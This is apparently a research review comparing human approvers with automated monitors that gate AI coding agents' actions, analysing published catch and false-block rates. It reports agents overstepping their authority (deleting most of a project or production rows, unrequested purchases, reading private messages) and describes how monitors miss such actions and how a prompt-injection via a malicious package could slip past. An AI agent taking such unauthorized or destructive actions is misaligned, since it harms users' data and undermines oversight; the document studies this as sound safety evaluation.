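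The last row matters because Claude Code returns to ordinary approval prompts if the monitor blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The testers approved 85% of the commands that the monitor blocked. If every block became an ordinary prompt for users like them, most of the monitor's protection would be lost. Users would probably read a prompt more carefully after seeing three blocks in a row, but the experiment didn't test this.

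The confidence intervals are too narrow if the testers saw only a few different commands, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. If there were nine, each shown to 117 people, and the monitor always blocked eight of them and always allowed the ninth, it would have blocked 936 of 1,053, almost exactly the published result. But its score would effectively be eight out of nine, with an interval from about 57% to 98%. The human rate has the same weakness, since a different set of commands might have alarmed more people.

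### Fatigue accounts for few of the misses

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's catch rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes as people no longer paying close attention after a lot of clicking.

Even the testers who saw the command early missed it 83% of the time. If everyone had stayed as alert as they were at the start, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%, so declining alertness doesn't explain most of the misses. Testers may have brought the habit of clicking through from other software, or they may never have thought of the prompts as part of the job. Busse and colleagues found something similar with pop-up dialogs, where nearly three quarters of people missed the change after a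 single harmless dialog.

The decline may also be partly due to differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether the position of the swapped prompt was random, or how many testers had already seen 50 prompts. Someone who approves everything instantly gets through prompts faster than someone who reads them, so the group that reached 50 may have included a larger share of people who were careless from the start.

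Late in a session, the testers were paying little attention and caught only 5% of dangerous actions. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of prompts overall. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often, their catch rate was hardly better than refusing at random.

Ignorance is a less likely explanation. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 plays, players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the machine. They knew it was a test and about a third of the commands were threats. They may also have known more about shell commands than the testers, since some came from the programmers' forum Hacker News. Still, the gap between missing 12% and 86% is so large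 that attention or motivation probably explains most of it.

### Nothing to lose

The testers had little reason to care what the command did, because the practice environment it might have wrecked belonged to somebody else and refusing it might have delayed a task they were being paid to finish. The vendor recorded their answers but not what they noticed, so some of the 910 may have seen the danger and approved the command anyway. Many participants in the laboratory study of browser warnings gave much the same reasons for clicking through.

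Developers whose own files are at risk have more reason than paid testers to read what they approve, but many programmers run agents on an employer's code. When eicker started a discussion of the study on the forum Lemmy, one commenter admitted to approving everything because it was "not my responsibility". This is only one anonymous remark, but no experiment with paid testers can rule out the same attitude among real users.

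The testers' job should also have been easier because they knew someone was evaluating them and the commands were blatant. In real work, agents' mistakes often look like part of the task. Another commenter in the Lemmy discussion had an agent tidy up two old folders by deleting everything that matched `open3d*`. The agent also deleted the new version, which was in a folder called `Open3D-main`, because Windows ignores capitalization in file names. An approver could have read the command carefully and still allowed it.

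The agent in that story was running with automatic approval, so testing with blatant commands probably overstates the monitor's catch rate too. When Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code's monitor on 24 cases of overreach, it missed 10. Both of the August catch rates would probably be lower for ordinary mistakes, but we can't estimate by how much from this experiment.

The gap is large enough to remain after a sizable correction for the testers' motivation. If people with something at stake caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, less than half the monitor's rate. A larger correction may be reasonable, because in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to decide on each action approved only 40.3% of the overreach they saw. But those actions were different, and nobody ran Claude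 Code's monitor on them.

### The missing false-block rate

Anthropic published no false-block rate for the testers or the monitor on this experiment's prompts. The monitor's 89% could therefore come partly from strictness, and the paired table can't show how much, because every command in it was dangerous. Both kinds of error can be measured. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people with a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of legitimate ones.

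We can at least ask how strict the monitor would have to be for strictness alone to explain the result. Suppose the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, the production figure. With a catch rate of 13.6%, their d′ is

$$z(0.136) - z(0.03) = -1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78$$

A monitor with the same d′ could catch 89% of dangerous commands only if it also blocked about 67% of harmless ones, which would make it unusable. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the real monitor wrongly blocked about 10% of authorized actions. According to Anthropic, only about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto contain any block.

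The monitor was almost certainly better than the testers at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, at least when the dangerous ones were blatant. How much the monitor interrupts work is still unknown.

### The vendor's own test

Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the monitor and decided what to publish. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which makes miscounting less likely but doesn't prevent bias in the choice of commands. Anthropic designed the monitor to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and an employee asked for examples of clearly dangerous commands would probably think of the same kinds. The announcement doesn't list the commands, and without them other researchers can't repeat the comparison or try it with their own commands.

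The day after the announcement, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) agreed with its main point, that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe, but noted that the monitor still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worried more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic had reported that no such attack succeeded against auto mode in a separate test, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation.

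Willison's example was a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but the program it fetches steals the user's data. Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop this. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. A human approver would have the same problem as the monitor, because the command doesn't show what the program does.

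The 11% is the share of dangerous commands that the monitor lets through, not a share of everything the agent does. Some of the forum critics misread it, including one who compared it to buying water when 11% of the bottles might be contaminated. If 5 of every 1,000 actions are dangerous, the monitor would let through about 0.55 of them and people like the testers about 4.3. The monitor's advantage would disappear if auto mode led someone to run nearly eight times as many actions. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more code changes, which is far below an eightfold increase, although the number of actions per change can vary.

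A better objection from the same discussion was that the prompts are badly designed. Few people read the thirtieth request to run `grep`, a command that only searches text. Anthropic compared its monitor with Claude Code's existing prompts, which constantly interrupt people for harmless things. The experiment is good evidence against that system but much weaker evidence against human approval in general, because it doesn't show how people would do with a tenth as many prompts, or with prompts that explained what a command would change.

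eicker objected that auto mode leaves the judgement to the same AI it is supposed to restrain. A monitor built on a related model could share the agent's blind spots, and this experiment can't settle the point because the dangerous commands didn't come from the agent. Somebody wrote them and put them on the screen. An agent's own mistakes would be a harder test, since whatever reasoning made a bad command seem sensible to the agent might also persuade the monitor.

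Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, but in October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

### How people treat the real prompts

Anthropic supplemented the experiment with data from ordinary use. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. The rejections show that the same people will read a dialog and object when it concerns something they have an opinion on, although this doesn't show that they would spot a harmful command.

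The approval rate may have been rising. Anthropic put it at roughly 93% in May, which would mean refusals fell from about 7% of prompts to 3% within a few months. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have proposed fewer objectionable actions, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

All these figures exclude actions for which no prompt appeared. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command that starts with `python`. A Python command can delete files or send them over the network, so this rule permits nearly anything. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. The share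 with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Even new users let the agent run everything without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people give it more freedom as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

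Improving prompts can't help in sessions where the user has switched them off. Suppose a quarter of sessions have no prompts and dangerous actions are equally common in every session. An approver who catches 80% of the dangerous actions they see would then stop 60% of the total, a perfect approver would stop 75%, and one who matched the testers' rate of 13.6% would stop about 10%. The true figures would be lower, because the broad rules also suppress prompts in sessions where the user hasn't switched them off.

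Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has had the same problem. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that its default mode stopped for approval on routine network calls and simple Python scripts. Frustrated users switched to Full Access mode, in which the environment enforces no rules. In an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval, which would take six hours at thirty seconds each.

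Switching prompts off isn't always lazy. Someone who runs an agent in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer with nothing valuable on it, loses very little by doing so. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the sessions without prompts ran in such machines.

### Damage reports from users who weren't asked

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows what can happen when the files do matter. ("YOLO mode" means letting an agent run without prompts.) Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software problems, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. The researchers left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

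Of the 290 reports, which cover 13 tools, 158 describe actual harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness that nobody had yet shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, then checked its work and refined the definitions.

User review was a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had chosen to let actions run with automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. These add up to 111, so six reports must have involved both problems. In about three quarters of the cases where human review failed, then, no prompt appeared, so the user had no chance to judge the command.

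One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up some duplicate files. The protection was still off when the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% described a loss that was at least partly permanent.

The similarity between the 28% of reports (80 of 290) and the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts doesn't show that switching prompts off hardly raises the risk. The reports cover different tools and an earlier period, many describe software weaknesses unrelated to the user's settings, and people don't always mention which mode they were using. People also don't file a report when they read a prompt, see the danger and press "No", so the collection can show how approval fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

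Some OpenAI users had a similar experience in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted their files. An investigation quoted by Willison found that this happened most often when people had turned on full access without using a sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files, or automatic review.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's last comparison comes closest to measuring what users care about, whether anything terrible happened. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database, which live customers depend on.

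Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the result could be different across all sessions. The hypothetical numbers below keep Anthropic's two percentages but assume that its safety system flagged auto mode sessions three times as often.

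| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
| Serious harm per 100,000 sessions | 63 | 72 |

Auto mode looks much safer among flagged sessions but slightly more dangerous across all sessions. The two modes would look equally safe if auto mode sessions were flagged about 2.6 times as often as sessions in the other mode. Anthropic hasn't published the flagging rates, so we don't know how close the real ratio is to 2.6.

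The rates could differ for several reasons. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, and a longer session gives the agent more chances to trigger a flag. The safety system might also flag a session because the agent attempted something dangerous, even if the monitor blocked it. Every successful block would then add a harmless session to the auto mode group and lower its percentage. Longer sessions could also bias the comparison against auto mode, because the agent gets more done in them and has more opportunities to cause harm. Auto mode's rate of harm per action might therefore be lower than the figures suggest.

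Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. They might have used it for routine work and kept manual approval for changes to production systems, as Anthropic recommends. Manual sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if both modes were equally good at preventing them. Early users of auto mode may also have been more skilled, or better at giving their agents clear instructions.

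Anthropic didn't say how many flagged sessions there were, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the difference. With 1,000 flagged sessions in each group, the gap would be 63 harmful sessions against 24, far too large to be chance, but with 100 in each it would be about 6 against 2, which could easily be chance. Publishing the total and flagged sessions for each mode would address both the flagging problem and the missing sample size. Separating the effect of the mode from the kind of work people use it for would require randomly assigning users to modes.

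## Experiments in which people approve or refuse an agent's actions

Three other projects from 2026 mixed acceptable and unacceptable actions, so they at least partly capture both kinds of error, unlike the Claude Code experiment. All three simulated the agent's actions, so a wrong answer did no real damage.

### One simulated day, three ways of asking

For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan recruited 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated personal assistant through a day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's stated goals and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

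One group of 34 people answered an approval prompt for every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 5.9% of the required ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

Another group of 44 people answered only the prompts that a monitor passed on. Before the study, Yan had the model Claude Sonnet 5 judge each action against the user's task and either allow it or escalate it to the person. The model escalated all seven overreach actions, as well as three required ones: moving a promotional email to the trash, booking a $35 ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. People then approved 46.1% of the overreach, so the model and the people together caught 53.9%.

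If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach and also 27% of the required actions. Passing the decisions to people let most of the required work go ahead, since they approved about 117 of the 132 prompts for it, but it also let through nearly half the overreach. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the harm the overreach could do, which is far greater for a production database than for a $12 insurance policy.

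The flags don't seem to have made people more suspicious. Yan had told this group that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, and seven of their ten prompts were for overreach. They took about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with 8 in the group that saw every action. They approved slightly more of the overreach than that group did, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Their overall approval rate was lower (59% compared with 73%), but that doesn't show they were more careful.

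### Whether a call to the airport is overreach

A good part of the miss rate comes from one action, in which the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the user's flight without being asked. Most people would probably consider this helpful, and 88% of those who saw every action approved it. The table shows how often each group approved each overreach action when a prompt appeared. The last column is for the 35 people who wrote their own rules.

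| Overreach action | Prompt for every action | Prompt only if flagged | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
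| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All except the airport call | 32.4% | 39.8% | 60.7% |

The call's label, one of seven, is debatable. If the call is excluded, the people who saw every action approved 66 of 204 overreach actions instead of 96 of 238, which raises their catch rate from 59.7% to 67.6%.

The other six labels are also debatable, but for a different reason. Someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" and presses "Allow" has authorized the purchase, even if they hadn't asked for it. This counts as a miss in the study because the task didn't require insurance, but the person may have wanted it. The money was also imaginary, so participants had less reason to refuse.

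Some approvals conflicted with what people had said earlier. Before the simulated day, everyone answered eight questions about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about or never do. People in the group with their own rules later saw prompts for 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 (43%). Yan's data can't show whether they changed their minds after seeing the specific case or approved things they didn't want.

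### Why people's own rules let more through

Writing rules in advance ought to help, because a person can decide calmly that an assistant should never read their bank records, and later prompts can't wear them down. In Yan's study, people in the group that wrote rules in advance chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

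This group blocked only 39.6% of the overreach, the lowest share of the three groups. After adjustment, that was 20.1 percentage points below the group that saw every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap to the group with the monitor was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The main reason is that people rarely used the rules to allow or block actions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "never" for only 16. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so a person had explicitly approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

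Choosing "ask" makes sense for someone who doesn't know what requests will come. A ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22.4% of the software practitioners surveyed about permissions likewise said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to answer each request. But this can't be the whole explanation, because every private-data action in Yan's scenario was overreach and 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask" for that category. If all 35 had chosen "never" for private data, the share of overreach that went ahead would have fallen from 60% to about 46%.

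Why these people approved so much more at the prompts is harder to explain. Selection can explain only a small part of the difference. Someone who writes a "never" rule is no longer prompted about actions they would probably have refused, but even when every overreach action is counted, including those the rules settled automatically, 60% went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action.

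People may have felt that they had already taken precautions, or they may have seen a prompt they had requested as a sign that the system was working, but both explanations are guesses. Yan added late recruits only to this group, which could have biased the comparison, but the gap was slightly larger (25 points) among those who joined while assignment was still random. All three groups reported feeling in control, so asking users how protected they felt would not have revealed the problem.

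### More evidence at the prompt

Yan's participants saw a plain description of each action, which was enough to recognize most of the overreach. Other actions look harmless unless the approver knows what came before. Suppose a user asks an agent to check some supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Later the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the full invoice records, which the user had said not to send.

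In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026), Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better display helps people catch such requests. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four displays. Each person judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in total.

The bare prompt gave a short description of the action. The detailed prompt added the exact file, recipient and other arguments. The log added the user's original instructions and a chronological list of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth display, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but put the user's restriction at the top, highlighted the steps that mattered, and described their combined effect in a sentence or two above the buttons. It did not indicate whether that effect broke the restriction.

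To separate better judgement from greater strictness, the table includes d′ and a measure of the threshold called the criterion, or c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in the terms used here is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false-block rate})\bigr)$$

A positive c means the approver leans towards approving, and a lower c means they refuse more readily. Both measures are calculated here from the published counts, treating each group of 20 as a single approver.

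| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 s |

People with more evidence seem to have become both better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones and more willing to refuse. If the ledger group had kept its d′ but refused harmless requests only as often as the bare-prompt group, it would have caught about 65% of unsafe ones. By that estimate, better judgement accounts for roughly 20 of the 31 points by which the catch rate rose, and strictness for the other 11. By contrast, the AI reviewers that Chen and colleagues tested became stricter when given longer accounts of an assistant's checking, but their judgement barely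 improved. Those accounts only described effort, though, while the log and the ledger contained facts that the reader needed.

These results may not all hold up in a larger study. The fall in unsafe approvals from the bare prompt to the ledger is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 20 people per display. The rise in d′ is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from about zero to 1.1, and even that overstates the precision because it treats all decisions as independent. The fall in approvals of harmless actions, from 110 of 120 to 103 of 120, could also be due to chance.

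Hossain and colleagues are most interested in comparing the log with the ledger, because the two differ only in how they arrange the facts. After adjustment, they estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. They estimate that harmless approvals fell by 1.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger, though the interval only just excludes zero. The ledger showed no advantage for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, in either arrangement.

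The bare prompt may also look better here than it would in practice. In the two groups for which the paper gives a breakdown, a third of the unsafe requests were of a kind that people could recognize from the request itself. If people with the bare prompt had caught all of those and refused the rest only as often as they refused harmless requests, they would have caught about 39% of the unsafe requests, not far below the 45% they actually caught. So they may have been close to guessing on the violations that the ledger was built to expose.

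The median decision took 17 seconds longer with the ledger than with the bare prompt, which adds up to about 4.7 hours over 1,000 prompts. If 5 of those prompts were dangerous and the catch rates stayed the same, the ledger would catch about 1.5 more, or one for every three hours of extra reading. That is worthwhile if the alternative is sending confidential records to the wrong person, but few users would accept it for every file an agent wants to edit. The study also assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. In a real product, software would have to work out the consequences, and its mistakes could mislead the approver.

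### A browser game with 409,000 decisions

Wauters's browser game collected far more decisions under much looser conditions. People made about 409,000 decisions in 60-second plays, with each player deciding roughly once every six seconds. The average player missed one in three threats across all types.

| Type of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the machine | 11.7% |
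| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package with a deceptively similar name | 33.4% |
| Reading things outside the project | Opening a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

The most-missed command was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of players approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and its text was printed just above the prompt. Players missed this command and two similar ones 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other threats of the same type. Some evidently didn't read the log, and others may have read it without understanding what the script did. Hossain's ledger helps more with misunderstanding the script than with not reading the log.

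Players also refused many harmless commands. They refused `rm -rf dist/`, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time. They refused a command that stopped a program to free up a network port 43% of the time, and one that pointed the package installer at a company's internal server 59% of the time. By comparison, they refused a script that leaked data only 35% of the time. They seem to have judged commands largely by how alarming they looked, as experienced programmers might with six seconds to decide.

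Wauters gives no overall false-block rate, and these three commands were chosen as examples that players routinely blocked, so they aren't representative of the others. Some players seem to have scored well by being strict. Of all players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Catching every threat is also less impressive than it sounds, because a typical play contained only three or four.

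The game has obvious weaknesses as a measure of human approvers. Players chose to take part, could play repeatedly and risked losing only points and a few seconds when the game froze after a mistake. Misses rose towards the end of a play, possibly because of the time limit rather than fatigue. According to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the post that launched the game, some players submitted invented scores, including one for reviewing 465 commands in 60 seconds. The comparisons between commands are more trustworthy than the overall miss rate because the time pressure applied to every command.

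### Why the catch rates differ so much

| Study and condition | Prevalence among prompts | Forewarning | Information shown | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, prompt for every action | 39% | Earlier questions mentioned unrequested actions | Plain description | 60% | 6% |
| Yan, prompt only if flagged | 70% | The same, and told that the assistant asks when unsure | Plain description | 54% | 3% (11% of required actions that raised a prompt) |
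| Yan, own rules | 52% | Earlier questions mentioned unrequested actions | Plain description | 40% (33% at the prompts) | At least 3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, bare prompt | 50% | Acted as reviewers, with two practice rounds | Short description | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 50% | Acted as reviewers, with two practice rounds | Instructions, history and combined effect | 76% | 14% |
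| Wauters, game | 34% | Told to look for dangerous commands | Raw command and recent log | About 66% | No overall rate |
| Paid Claude Code testers | One command per session | None about the commands | Raw command | 13.6% | Not published |

The choice of test actions affects the catch rate at least as much as anything else in the table, so an experimenter can make human approvers look good or bad by choosing which actions to test. The people in Yan's study who saw every action caught 12% of the airport calls and 79% of the public posts. In the game, the catch rate was 35% for `npm run analyze` and 88% for obviously destructive commands. Both gaps are wider than the one between the best and worst averages in the three mixed experiments.

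Information is the only factor in the table that an experiment varied while holding the requests constant. None of the studies varied prevalence, and all three used a far higher share of bad actions than approvers see at work. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within what users authorized, agents overstepped in 19.2% of tasks. Even at that high rate, only about 0.6% of prompts would involve a bad action if every task produced 30 prompts and each task where the agent overstepped included one bad action.

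Correcting for the rarity of dangerous commands closes only part of the gap between the game's players and the Claude Code testers. By the logarithmic estimate from the airport research, the players' 88% catch rate for obviously destructive commands would fall to about 76% if 1 in 50 commands were dangerous and 60% if 1 in 1,000 were. Even the 60% rate is more than four times the testers' 13.6%.

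Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what people thought their task was. In the three mixed experiments, participants only had to decide on the agent's actions, whereas the testers had come to write code. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents, and only 8.6% of those who saw just a basic notice reported anything unusual. However, this measures what people noticed, not what they would have approved.

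Programmers' own accounts suggest that their attention at work lies somewhere between these situations. Of the practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are in surveys like this.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who didn't. They may use agents more, which would give them more chances to hear of problems and to get tired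 of approval prompts.

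## Automated action monitors and what their published error rates measure

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published error rates for their action monitors that look far better than most of those measured in people. The highest was a miss rate of 17%. Other researchers have since tested the same products and found miss rates as high as 93%. Most of the gap comes from differences in which actions were tested and who decided which of them a monitor should stop.

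### How auto mode decides

Claude Code sorts an agent's actions before any model judges them. Anthropic described three tiers in March 2026:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as one allowing a particular test command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
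3. Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands and web requests.

Auto mode suspends broad rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands skip the monitor.

The monitor's quick first stage gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the second stage gets the same material and reasons about it before deciding.

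Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't sway the monitor toward approval, and the outputs because an attacker could hide instructions in them. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic also tried a monitor that read everything, which was worse at catching overreach, and one that read only the commands, which had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

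Users can lift most blocks by asking for the specific action. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the example of a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. A request to "force-push this branch" authorizes it, but a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't.

### How Auto-review decides

Codex's agent can act freely inside a sandbox but must ask before it reaches the network or changes files elsewhere. In Auto-review mode, a second agent answers these requests instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands and their output. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. It therefore has more evidence than Anthropic's monitor, but also more text that could mislead it.

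The reviewer weighs how risky an action is against how clearly the user authorized it, and OpenAI lets it approve even a high-risk action if the authorization is strong enough. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests it received. The agent then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

### The published rates

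| Monitor | Error rate | Test cases | Source of the cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 0.4% false blocks | 10,000 | Anthropic employees' real tool calls | 0.3–0.5% |
| Auto mode | 17% misses | 52 | Real overreach that an employee refused or someone flagged later | 9–30% |
| Auto mode | 5.7% misses | 1,000 | Invented attempts to send data outside | 4–7% |
| Auto-review | 0.9% false blocks (99.1% approved) | Not given | Real requests that users had approved | – |
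| Auto-review | 9.7% misses (90.3% caught) | Not given | Invented cases of overreach | – |

The intervals for auto mode are calculated from Anthropic's percentages and case counts. The 17% miss rate corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true miss rate for such actions could be anywhere from less than a tenth to a third. OpenAI's 90.3% could come from catching 28 of 31 cases, with an interval of 75 to 97%, or 903 of 1,000, with an interval of 88 to 92%.

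Anthropic also published the rates for the first stage alone, which wrongly blocked 8.5% of the real tool calls and missed 6.6% of the real overreach. Adding the second stage removed about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubled the missed overreach. The second stage did more than relax the threshold, since d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6, although these d′ values combine rates from two different sets of actions.

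With a false-block rate of 0.4%, many of a monitor's blocks can still be mistakes. If 5 in 1,000 actions are dangerous, a monitor with a miss rate of 17% would block about four dangerous actions and four harmless ones. The 0.4% is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't say how it established that the 10,000 calls were acceptable. Nor does it say whether the calls included file reads and edits, which never reach the monitor and would make the rate look lower.

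The 52 overreach cases include only those that somebody noticed. If unnoticed cases are harder to recognize, the monitor probably misses more than 17% of all overreach.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the monitor's instructions, but every rewording it tried did more harm than good.

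Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested their monitors against deliberate attacks, and some attacks still get through. Anthropic warns against treating its miss rate in those tests as the miss rate in ordinary use.

### When the user's approval is the answer key

OpenAI's 99.1% is the share of user-approved requests that Auto-review also approved. The remaining 0.9% is a false-block rate only if users were right to approve every request, and the experiments on approvers give little reason to assume they were.

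Suppose 9 of 1,000 user-approved requests were in fact dangerous. A perfect monitor would refuse those 9 and score 99.1% agreement with the users, the same as a monitor that allowed all 9 and refused 9 harmless requests. A monitor that approved everything would score 100%. The permission-predicting system trained on people's data-sharing choices has the same flaw.

The measure also leaves out the requests that users refused. A refusal is often a sign that somebody read the prompt, so it would be useful for OpenAI to report how many of these requests Auto-review would have approved. OpenAI listed the 99.1% under usability because it wanted to know whether Auto-review seldom interrupts its staff. The figure is good evidence of that, but it provides very little evidence about whether the interruptions are the right ones.

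### "Arguably a regression"

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action by hand.

The second comparison is between Anthropic's monitor and the assumed careful reviewer, because Anthropic had not measured how many of the 52 actions a careful person would miss. Auto mode would be a regression only if careful people missed fewer than 17% of such actions. They might, but experienced programmers who knew to look for security problems missed 46% of the planted flaws in a short piece of code.

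The 52 cases don't show how often human approvers catch overreach. Employees had refused some of them, so the human approver was right by definition in those cases. Anthropic doesn't say how many they refused, and calculating a human catch rate would also require knowing how much overreach the same employees had let through unnoticed.

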